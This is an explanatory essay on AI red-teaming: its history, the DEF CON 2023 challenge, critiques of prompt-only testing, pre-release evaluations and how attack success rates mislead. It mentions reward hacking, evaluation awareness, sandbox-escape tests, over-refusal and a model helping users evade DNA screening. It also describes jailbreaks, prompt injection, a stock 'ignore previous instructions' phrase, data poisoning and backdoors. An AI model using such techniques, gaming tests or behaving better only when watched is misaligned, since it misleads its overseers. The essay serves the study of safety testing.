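# The limits of AI red-teaming before release, and how testing must widen to safety, security and impact

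## What red-teaming means and how it came to mean prompting

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as an adversary and try to make a system fail. AI companies use it before they release a product, most visibly on large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tester types in requests, looks for answers the developer wanted to prevent (instructions for a crime, a slur, somebody's private data) and reports them to people who can fix the fault. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual exercise into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix faults and test later models. Much of the dispute about the method concerns the third step, which testers mostly carry out by writing prompts,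 the text a user gives to a model. Critics doubt that prompts alone can show whether a product is safe to use or hard to attack.

### From war games to computer networks

In the early nineteenth century the Prussian Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed *Kriegsspiel*, a war game that officers played on a map with small blocks for troops. In 1824 the king ordered a set for every regiment. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red-teaming to this game, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, "red-teaming" also took on a broader meaning. The US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge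 the assumptions behind their own side's plans, whether or not anyone was playing the enemy.

Computer security adopted the attacking side of the idea. The US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. In June 1997 the agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks and involved power and communications companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an official *red team* entry, which describes a group authorised to imitate a likely adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. NIST's *Red Team/Blue Team Approach* adds that the defenders, called the blue team, typically have to hold out over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions.

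Security professionals distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, in which testers look systematically for ways into a particular target and measure the risk of each. A red team examines the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, so a receptionist who lets a stranger into the server room counts as a finding. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the job "was to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment."

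### The word reaches language models

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. The team first looked mainly for security weaknesses, then widened its work to failures such as false and offensive output, which are usually classed as "responsible AI" issues. A 2020 report by OpenAI and a group of universities and nonprofits recommended red-teaming as a way to check developers' claims about their systems. Singh and colleagues trace the present form of the practice to three projects in 2022. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts that exposed faults in another. OpenAI brought in experts to look for bias, harassment and explicit content in its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and let them judge for themselves what counted as harmful.

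All three examined what a model produces, because with a generative model the company's own product writes the offending text. Earlier security work had protected computers from intruders, and content moderation had dealt with what users posted. Prompting also cost little, and anyone could do it. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, thousands of users with no special access began trading "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot past its restrictions. *Prompt hacking* is a convenient name for attacking a language model only through the text typed into it. Some security professionals never accepted that this was red-teaming. One of them told Singh and co-authors that colleagues look at tests for fairness or transparency and say "that's not really red-teaming".

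The table defines a few terms used in the argument, with examples from an imaginary bank that offers its customers a chat assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network on its own | The language model that composes the assistant's replies |
| System | The model with its software, data sources, tools, users and procedures | The model, the account database it can search, the customers, and the staff who take over hard cases |
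| Threat model | A statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have | A fraudster with an ordinary customer login who wants other people's account details |
| Safety | Freedom from harm through malfunction or ordinary use, with no attacker needed | The assistant fails this test if it gives an honest customer the wrong repayment date |
| Security | Resistance to a deliberate attacker who tries to corrupt, steal or misdirect the system | The assistant fails this test if the fraudster extracts a stranger's balance |
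| Reliability | How consistently and predictably the system does its task in the conditions of use | A question about fees gets the same correct answer a hundred times, spelling mistakes included |
| TEVV | Test, evaluation, verification and validation, the engineering family of methods to which red-teaming belongs | Engineers check the assistant against its written specification, then against what customers need |

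Writers distinguish safety from security in different ways. Singh and colleagues, for instance, use "AI safety" for the whole range of failures, including security failures.

### The DEF CON exercise of August 2023

The public came to associate red-teaming with prompting through an event at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised the event with the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House backed it, and Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI each supplied a language model, and the organisers concealed which company had supplied each one.

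Participants had 50 minutes on Chromebooks to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could, according to the organisers' statement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Harder challenges earned more points. Michigan Public (2023) reported 20 points for a false claim about a historical figure and 50 for a display of bias against a group of people. Other challenges required the model to produce a wrong answer in arithmetic, a fictitious law or mountain range, or a credit card number that the organisers had hidden in its instructions. In one, the model played a systems administrator at a fictitious firm and the participant had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. In the full list in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 20 of the 21 descriptions contain the words "get the model to", and the other contains "convince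 the model". None of the challenges involves the training data, the servers or the model's files.

The slides record 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages over two and a half days. Participants who thought they had met a challenge submitted the conversation for grading. They made 6,384 submissions, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides give 45.39%, which does not match these counts. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, put the share at about half, which is slightly too high. They also report more than 1,000 submissions for every challenge and more than 2,000 for the credit card number. Those figures cannot be right, because 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 challenges would be more than three times the recorded total. The credit card challenge had 2,350 conversations, so Friedler and colleagues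 probably mistook the number of conversations for the number of submissions.

Success varied a great deal by task. The rates below come from the organisers' 2024 report, as reported in the ITPro Today article *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The conversation counts come from the slides.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
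| Faulty arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| Hidden credit card number | 2,350 | more than half |
| Administrator rights at a fictitious firm | 1,378 | more than half |
| False statements about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection in favour of a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

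Hacker-style tricks did poorly. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Questions containing a false assumption, which a user with a mistaken belief could ask in good faith, worked far better. When one participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

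Readers can learn little about any one product from the pooled rates, because the companies did not supply comparable things. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) explains that some gave the organisers research models with little safety training, while others gave a model with added layers of protection. In the terms of the earlier table, participants attacked bare models in some conversations and parts of systems in others, and the data did not label which was which.

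Friedler and colleagues mainly criticise the list of challenges, which the organisers wrote in advance. A submission counted only if it matched an item on the list. Participants could therefore report a new route to a failure that somebody had already imagined, but had nowhere to report a kind of failure that nobody had imagined. Security people call these "unknown unknowns", and finding them is a large part of a red team's job. Some participants told Friedler and colleagues that this restriction kept the exercise from meeting the definition of red-teaming.

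The organisers had chosen the format deliberately. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of them contrasts it with a "live hacking" event, in which people get access to a device and look for whatever they can find. A contest with set tasks suited the DEF CON crowd and let beginners pick something easy. Set tasks are also much easier to grade, and Friedler and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming works better when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* nevertheless says the 2023 event aimed at discovery, because developers cannot foresee every exploit. One challenge came closer to this aim by asking for any harmful response, provided the participant used an injection technique (text written to override the developer's instructions) that was not on the organisers' handout.

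Even that challenge assumed a deliberate attack. At an earlier trial event, somebody typed "My kids are 3, 5, and 6" into an open-source model, which answered with a detailed story about a child kidnapping. AI Village's organiser recalls the case as a worry about participants' wellbeing. It is also an example of a serious failure that nobody had thought to list, triggered by a sentence an attacker would have no reason to write.

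### Jessica Ji's argument

Soon after the conference, Jessica Ji's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) explained what was wrong with calling this red-teaming. Ji wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. She starts from the older practice, in which a cyber red team tries to break into a system, or simulate damage to it, as a real attacker would. A person who coaxes a chatbot into a bad answer usually doesn't break into anything. They test a model that is already trained, using only ordinary language and without seeing its inner workings. Ji concludes that prompt hacking is more like stress testing, in which engineers push software to the edge of its normal conditions and watch how it behaves. OpenAI had made a similar point that March in its safety document for GPT-4, noting that the term red-teaming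 had come to cover work better described as stress or boundary testing.

She also objects that prompting works only on AI that accepts prompts, which many systems do not. A program that scores loan applications takes in figures and returns a number, and a camera that detects intruders takes in images. Such systems also need testing under stressful or unusual conditions, but a definition built around chatbots leaves them out. AI Village gives the example of people who evaded an AI detector by wearing a cardboard box.

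Ji argues that prompting favours safety at the expense of security. She defines safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, which is somewhat wider than the sense in the table above, and security as defending a system against malicious actors. The DEF CON list supports her argument. Only four of the 21 challenges gave the participant an intruder's goal or technique (the credit card number, the administrator rights and two on prompt injection), while most of the others were about false statements or bias. Ji's examples of other attacks include stealing the model itself, which frees the thief from every restriction the developer put on it, and extracting private data through a plugin, an add-on that connects a chatbot to other software. Attackers can also plant material in the training data to make the finished model behave as they want (data poisoning). A tester who only types into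 a chat window is unlikely to notice most of these attacks.

These points lead to Ji's most important conclusion for regulators, which is that a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model does not establish that the model is safe and secure. One company may use the term for a week of prompting and another for an attempt to steal the model. A law that requires "red-teaming" without defining it would accept either. Ji wants regulators to treat red-teaming as one phase of a longer testing process, with a shared definition that covers both safety and security. She still thinks prompting is a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing.

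Even in 2023, Ji's complaint fit the public contest and the publicity around GPT-4 better than the internal work of the best-equipped firms. Google's red team, which she cites, also tried to copy models and to plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen word or input sets off. NVIDIA's red team looked for attacks along the whole development process. Ji warns that smaller companies may lack the staff to do the same.

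The narrow meaning has nevertheless lasted. At DEF CON a year later, the organisers dropped the fixed list. They asked participants to find behaviour that departed from a single model's published documentation, and to give statistical evidence that the fault would recur. That answered part of the criticism, but participants still worked by prompting. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported from the same conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt, and that people there treated an attack on the model or its surrounding software as a separate kind of evaluation. Losing the older meaning does little damage if both kinds of test take place, but customers may assume that a company has tested for such attacks when it has only tested by prompting.

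## How a red-team exercise before release runs, and what it covers

No standard procedure exists for red-teaming an AI model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry exercises and the research literature, and found that exercises differed in purpose, in what they tested, in who took part and in what companies did with the results. Participants from universities, government and industry at a CSET workshop in December 2024 also acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices. Even so, most exercises go through roughly the same stages. A company chooses the harms to look for, finds testers and gives them access to the model. The testers attack the model, somebody judges its answers, and the company fixes what it can before deciding whether to release it.

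### Choosing the harms and the testers

Scale AI sells red-teaming to AI labs, businesses and public bodies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company prepares to test whether a model will help hackers. Before anyone prompts the model, Scale lists what the test will cover and writes scoring rules. The list includes eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

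Hacking is an awkward subject for such a list because attackers and defenders use the same software. A port scanner, for example, can help an attacker find unguarded ways into a network or help a security team find and close them. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They argue that in most other areas, few people who ask for dangerous detail have a good reason to want it, so a model that refuses by default does little harm.

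Companies also take test material from experience. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on difficult requests from real use of its products and from human red-teamers.

Who should do the testing depends largely on which harms the company chooses to test for. A company worried about biological weapons needs virologists, and one worried about hacking needs people who can break into networks. CSET describes this process as a set of predictions. The company guesses what effects its model will have on the world, and that guess determines who joins the team, which scenarios they try and what the developers do afterwards. If nobody expects a certain harm, the company is unlikely to recruit anyone who would recognise it.

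### Access and attack

Some testers get only the access an ordinary customer has, while others also learn much more because they get versions of the model with safeguards removed. For example, SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model in October and November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI supplied several versions of the same trained network. Some had all the safeguards of the finished product. One lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous biology. Another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards.

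By comparing these versions, a tester can separate what the model can do from what the safeguards stop it doing. CSET had suggested such comparisons to make red-teaming more scientific. OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, even deeper access. According to OpenAI, the institute received prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also says it switched off particular defences so that the institute could probe the others.

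Testers who attack by hand vary their wording, invent cover stories, or split a harmful task into several requests that each look innocent. SecureBio's virologists questioned the model themselves, and the group also ran fixed question sets and longer tasks in which the model worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the attacks, sends them and keeps the ones that work. The program is often another language model, as in the Google DeepMind project of 2022.

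### Judging, reporting and fixing

Two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Scale tries to limit this by having graders score the request and the reply separately. They rate the request before they see the reply, because the more dangerous the reply is, the more malicious the request looks. Then they judge how much closer the reply brought the user to doing harm. Working code brings a user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the program, though they still have to find a target.

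The two scores together determine the severity. If the model produces a working scanner, Scale records a medium finding when the user asked for help checking their own code and a critical one when the user named somebody else's system as the target. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, because three partial answers can add up to a finished tool.

The remaining stages can pass quickly. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. The main finding came from SecureBio's test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, even with the classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but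 SecureBio warned that a user could apply that help to a harmful sequence.

OpenAI supplied an updated version on November 6, and it refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Every version with full production safeguards had refused all the requests, but the fix still mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. The retest used the same benchmark that had exposed the fault, so it gives less assurance about other kinds of requests.

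Outside testers do not always control what the public reads about their work. SecureBio published its own account, but METR, another independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and its summary appeared in Anthropic's documentation. METR (2026) says that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

### Deciding on release

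After a bad result, a company usually adds safeguards or restricts who may use the model rather than shelving it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability and "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI released it with safeguards in both areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers its newest model as two products. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser protections, and organisations must apply to use it.

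The reasoning from test results to such decisions is often hard to follow. In one biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for those made with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

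Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic never made clear what result would have met the threshold. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes". His complaint is fair, because if a company sets no failing score in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the test could have changed the decision.

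### What one system card covers

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, 2026, describes testing that goes far beyond the prompting at DEF CON. The table sorts the tests that Mowshowitz discusses in his section-by-section review of the card.

| Kind of test | Tests in the Mythos 5.2 card | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
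| Prompt attacks | Harmlessness and the strength of the safeguards | A full chapter |
| Capability tests | Biology, hacking, and METR's assessment of AI research ability | Two chapters, with outside testing |
| Agent tests | Covert influence campaigns, hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads, escapes from a sealed test environment, harmful uploads to public software libraries | Extensive, across two chapters |
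| Reliability tests | Honesty, and behaviour on impossible tasks | Partial; no heading on whether repeated runs give the same result |
| Tests of training data or infrastructure | None among the review's headings | Absent or undisclosed |

Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card, so he may have passed over a routine test. One heading mentions training, but it concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, rather than an outsider planting material in the training data. Anthropic may also test its servers and data without publishing the results. CSET points out that companies have legitimate security reasons for keeping such details private, but a customer who reads the card still cannot tell whether Anthropic ran those tests.

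OpenAI's recent cards give somewhat more space to reliability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on health questions and another on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The hallucination tests include cases that users had flagged. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures in its tests of the model's conduct "does not establish reliability across settings".

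Even a test result in a system card can be easy to misread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model, working as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the results describe the model alone, and a customer using the whole system might see fewer failures.

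The Mythos 5.2 card also leaves a gap in its tests of the model's conduct. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether the model believed it was being tested and whether that belief influenced its behaviour. Anthropic found both in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the other results will look too good, but it might also behave worse if it treats the test as a game. We can't tell from the 43% figure which happened.

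### Scale's test of cyber misuse

Scale has also published results that allow comparison between companies. In September 2026 it sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts, each a single message with no follow-up. A language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

| Model | Share of prompts that produced a violation |
|---|---|
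| Leading open-weight model | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% |
| Two best closed models | Under 1% |

Anyone can download the trained network of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot keep a classifier between the network and someone who runs it on a private computer. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model that turns away honest developers protects nobody, because attackers can go to a more permissive one. That follows for ordinary requests, such as help with a port scanner, but the argument is weaker where the closed model is much more capable than anything an attacker could download.

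Scale has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need this kind of testing. Its figures are still useful, because the gap between 44% and less than 1% is too wide for small differences in grading to explain. But they measure something narrow. The published comparison used single messages and an automated judge, while Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and then having security experts judge what it built. An attacker who can try again after a refusal may well get more help than these rates suggest. The rates also don't show how often the two best models refused legitimate work. Scale checks this separately by writing four increasingly risky versions of one topic and seeing whether the model's caution rises with the risk.

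### Where the method works

Red-teaming by prompt is cheap and open to outsiders, as DEF CON showed, and it produces evidence that a developer can't easily dismiss. If a tester gets a model to write working attack code, the flaw exists, whatever the model's average benchmark score. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra within a week of SecureBio's report, and a general warning about biological risk would probably not have had that effect.

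According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none. How far a success rate can narrow that uncertainty depends partly on statistics, which the next section covers. People outside the field still tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. The exercise only measures the model, and any improvement depends on what the developer does with the findings.

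Prompting is better at finding some flaws than others. In their brief on DEF CON for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler and colleagues wrote that red-teaming can succeed only if people agree on what counts as a flaw. People can agree that a leaked credit card number is a flaw, but when some readers find an answer insulting and others find it accurate, the result depends on whoever wrote the rules. Friedler and colleagues also objected to the fixed list of challenges, which implies a second condition, that testers can report flaws nobody expected.

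Singh and colleagues' later study for the institute draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. They ask who gets to define bad behaviour, and whether an exercise protects the public or merely uses it for labour. They want the public to help judge harms in ways that go beyond testing systems already built. A week before release, a company can still fix a rude answer, but it is unlikely to reconsider whether it should have built the product.

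### What testers miss

CSET reports from its workshop that most exercises examined one model by itself, although many of the harms that worry policymakers depend on what surrounds the model. CSET gives the example of a hacker who gains access to a powerful language model. How much the model helps depends on the hacker's skill, how they use the model and the network they want to enter. Red-teaming the model may imitate the hacker's skill and use of the model, but it reveals nothing about the network. Similarly, if an app passes data between a language model and a search engine, testers who examine only the model will miss faults in how the two interact.

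Developers have partly answered this criticism since 2024. The Mythos 5.2 card contains many tests of agents that use tools, and SecureBio tested OpenAI's model together with its production safeguards. But a developer cannot test every customer's setup. The imaginary bank from the previous section would connect the model to its own account database and staff, and neither appears in any system card. CSET recommends testing whole systems where possible and adding limited early releases to a small group of real users to see how people behave. Later proposals extend testing across the whole life of a system.

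An exercise also tests a model at one point in time. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot. Within days, GPT-6.2 Astra went from refusing 2.1% of SecureBio's screening requests to refusing all of them. That change was an improvement, but an update can also accidentally remove a protection. CSET therefore wants developers to repeat their exercises regularly.

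CSET warns that testers' expertise may not fit the goals of the exercise, and that they may not resemble either the model's ordinary users or its most skilled attackers. For example, a team that speaks only English will learn little about how a model answers a frightened teenager who writes in Swahili, and a team that relies on translation may miss slang or a veiled threat.

Time and working conditions also affect the results. DEF CON participants had 50 minutes each, and SecureBio had four days before its first report. Professional testers may spend hours prompting models to describe violence or abuse and reading the output, which is distressing and can dull their judgement. Companies publish few details of how they run their tests, so readers often cannot tell who did the work, in which languages or for how long.

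### What automation adds

Programs can make far more attempts than people can. OpenAI said it spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, released in August 2025, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said they had got past the model's restrictions. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard type of AI chip, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. An hour of computing isn't equal to an hour of an expert's attention, but a program can retry an attack with thousands of small changes and repeat the whole search after each update. It also spares people from reading much of the worst material.

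Automated tests can also show which route into a system is weakest. OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through the chat. Attacks on the same version succeeded 3.77% of the time on average when OpenAI hid hostile instructions in outside content that an agent had to process, and testing only the chat would have missed this weakness.

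People still have to choose the attacking program's target and its rule for recognising success. The program can find new ways to get an answer that the rule forbids, but it will miss harmful answers that the rule doesn't cover. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and outside testers alongside the automated search. Neither the automated search for jailbreaks nor GPT-Red's attacks through the chat would show whether somebody had tampered with the training data, or whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers.

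## What the numbers from red-teaming can show

When a program can attack a model thousands of times, nobody reads every conversation. Developers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. People use these rates to decide which of two models is safer, or whether an update helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often cannot support such conclusions. The team works at Microsoft and draws most of its examples from research on jailbreaks.

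### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years on the new drug and after three on the standard treatment, the comparison would be worthless however many patients they enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent mistake in well-known jailbreaking studies.

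An attack success rate is also an estimate, and a threat model determines what it estimates. In their version, a threat model has three parts:

- a rule for which answers count as harmful, as an ideal expert would apply it
- a distribution of goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, resources and number of tries

Testers want to know the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from that distribution, under those conditions. They can't observe it directly, so they use a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the ideal expert. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model.

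Comparing two rates can therefore mislead because they estimate different quantities, or because the prompts or the judge measure the intended quantity badly. The definition of harm also has to be relevant to safety, not just precise. If a study defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus", it could measure that perfectly and readers would still learn nothing about safety.

The list of goals has to suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, which testers should attack with questions about banking. A low attack success rate on a general list of prompts about weapons would give the bank very little evidence about whether its chatbot leaks account balances.

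Even the choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. The success rate at DEF CON was 42% among the conversations that participants chose to submit, but about 15% among all conversations.

### What repeated tries do to a rate

In jailbreaking research, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals achieved, though the term suggests the share of attacks that work. A goal might be to get instructions for a phishing website. One tester may ask once for each goal, while another asks hundreds of times and counts the goal as achieved if any answer qualifies.

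The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that one try succeeds and *K* the number of tries, and suppose the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 0.01 and *K* is 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. For the same weakness, a tester who counted each try separately would report a success rate of 1%, while one who counted whether any of the 392 tries reached the goal would report 98%.

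The number 392 comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta. Their own method, generation exploitation, kept the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They took eight answers under each of 49 settings, for 392 answers per request, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. The other method, greedy coordinate gradient, adds a string of odd characters to the request and refines it over 500 steps. They took one answer from this method, using the final string.

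Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method, generation exploitation, and 0.31 for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But their method succeeded on a request if the best-looking of 392 answers passed the judge, while the rival had only one answer per request. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but these figures don't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives the rival 392 tries, using strings from its intermediate steps.

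They also reran part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 requests and 49 answers to each under every setting. The rate for single answers stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). The rate for the best of 49 answers rose as the settings became more random.

The gap arises because the average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always work and 80 never do. The average success rate is 0.2, and after 49 tries only those 20 requests will have worked. If instead every request works one time in five, the average is still 0.2, but after 49 tries nearly every request will have worked at least once. Random settings shifted Llama 2 some way towards this more even pattern. Many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally,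 and others worked less often.

So nobody can convert an average success rate for single tries into a rate for persistent attackers without knowing how the success rate varies across prompts. In Scale AI's comparison of models' willingness to help hackers, the two best models produced violations on under 1% of single-message prompts. Suppose the true figure was 0.5%. If every prompt had that same chance of working on each try, 50 tries at each would succeed on about 22% of prompts. If a few prompts always worked and the others never did, the rate would stay at 0.5%.

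Repeating a plain request is also a surprisingly strong attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 tries per goal, and compared them with plain requests sent only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 of the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a successful attack. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. Still, anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works after many tries should first show that it beats repeating the plain request. The 83% result can't be assumed to hold for current models, which have had years of further safety work.

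Each way of counting suits a different situation. The rate for many tries better describes an attacker who can keep asking and can recognise a useful answer. A much smaller *K* is more realistic if the company closes an account after three suspicious requests, or if the attacker can't tell a working recipe from a useless one. Testers should state in the threat model which of these attackers they had in mind.

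### Prompts that were not harmful

A high rate might also mean that the testers asked for things a model ought to provide. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. The requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, when sent once without a jailbreak. The rate reached 80% or more in some categories, including adult content.

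Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. One request about adult content asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. The political activities category had similar problems. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the category's ten requests, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

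This also affects their own 83%, because they used the same 160 requests. The figure is still useful for comparing repetition with jailbreaks on one list, but it does not mean that Llama 2 gave dangerous help on 83% of dangerous topics.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a rate

Even with good prompts, the judge will misread some answers. The size of the resulting error depends on three quantities:

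- *a* is the true probability that an attack succeeds, with one try per goal.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags.

A harmful answer appears with probability *a*, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those answers. A harmless answer appears with probability 1 − *a*, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that testers should expect to see:

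expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Attacks on both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistake on them, and these error rates produce the result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
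| Harmful answers flagged, TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Harmless answers flagged, FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A buyer would choose System A for no good reason. Using the same judge for both systems and checking its overall accuracy didn't prevent the error. Testers can correct for the judge's mistakes if they measure them separately for each system, for instance by having people label a sample of answers. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which returns 0.5 for both systems here. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely check judges in this way, let alone publish the results for each model.

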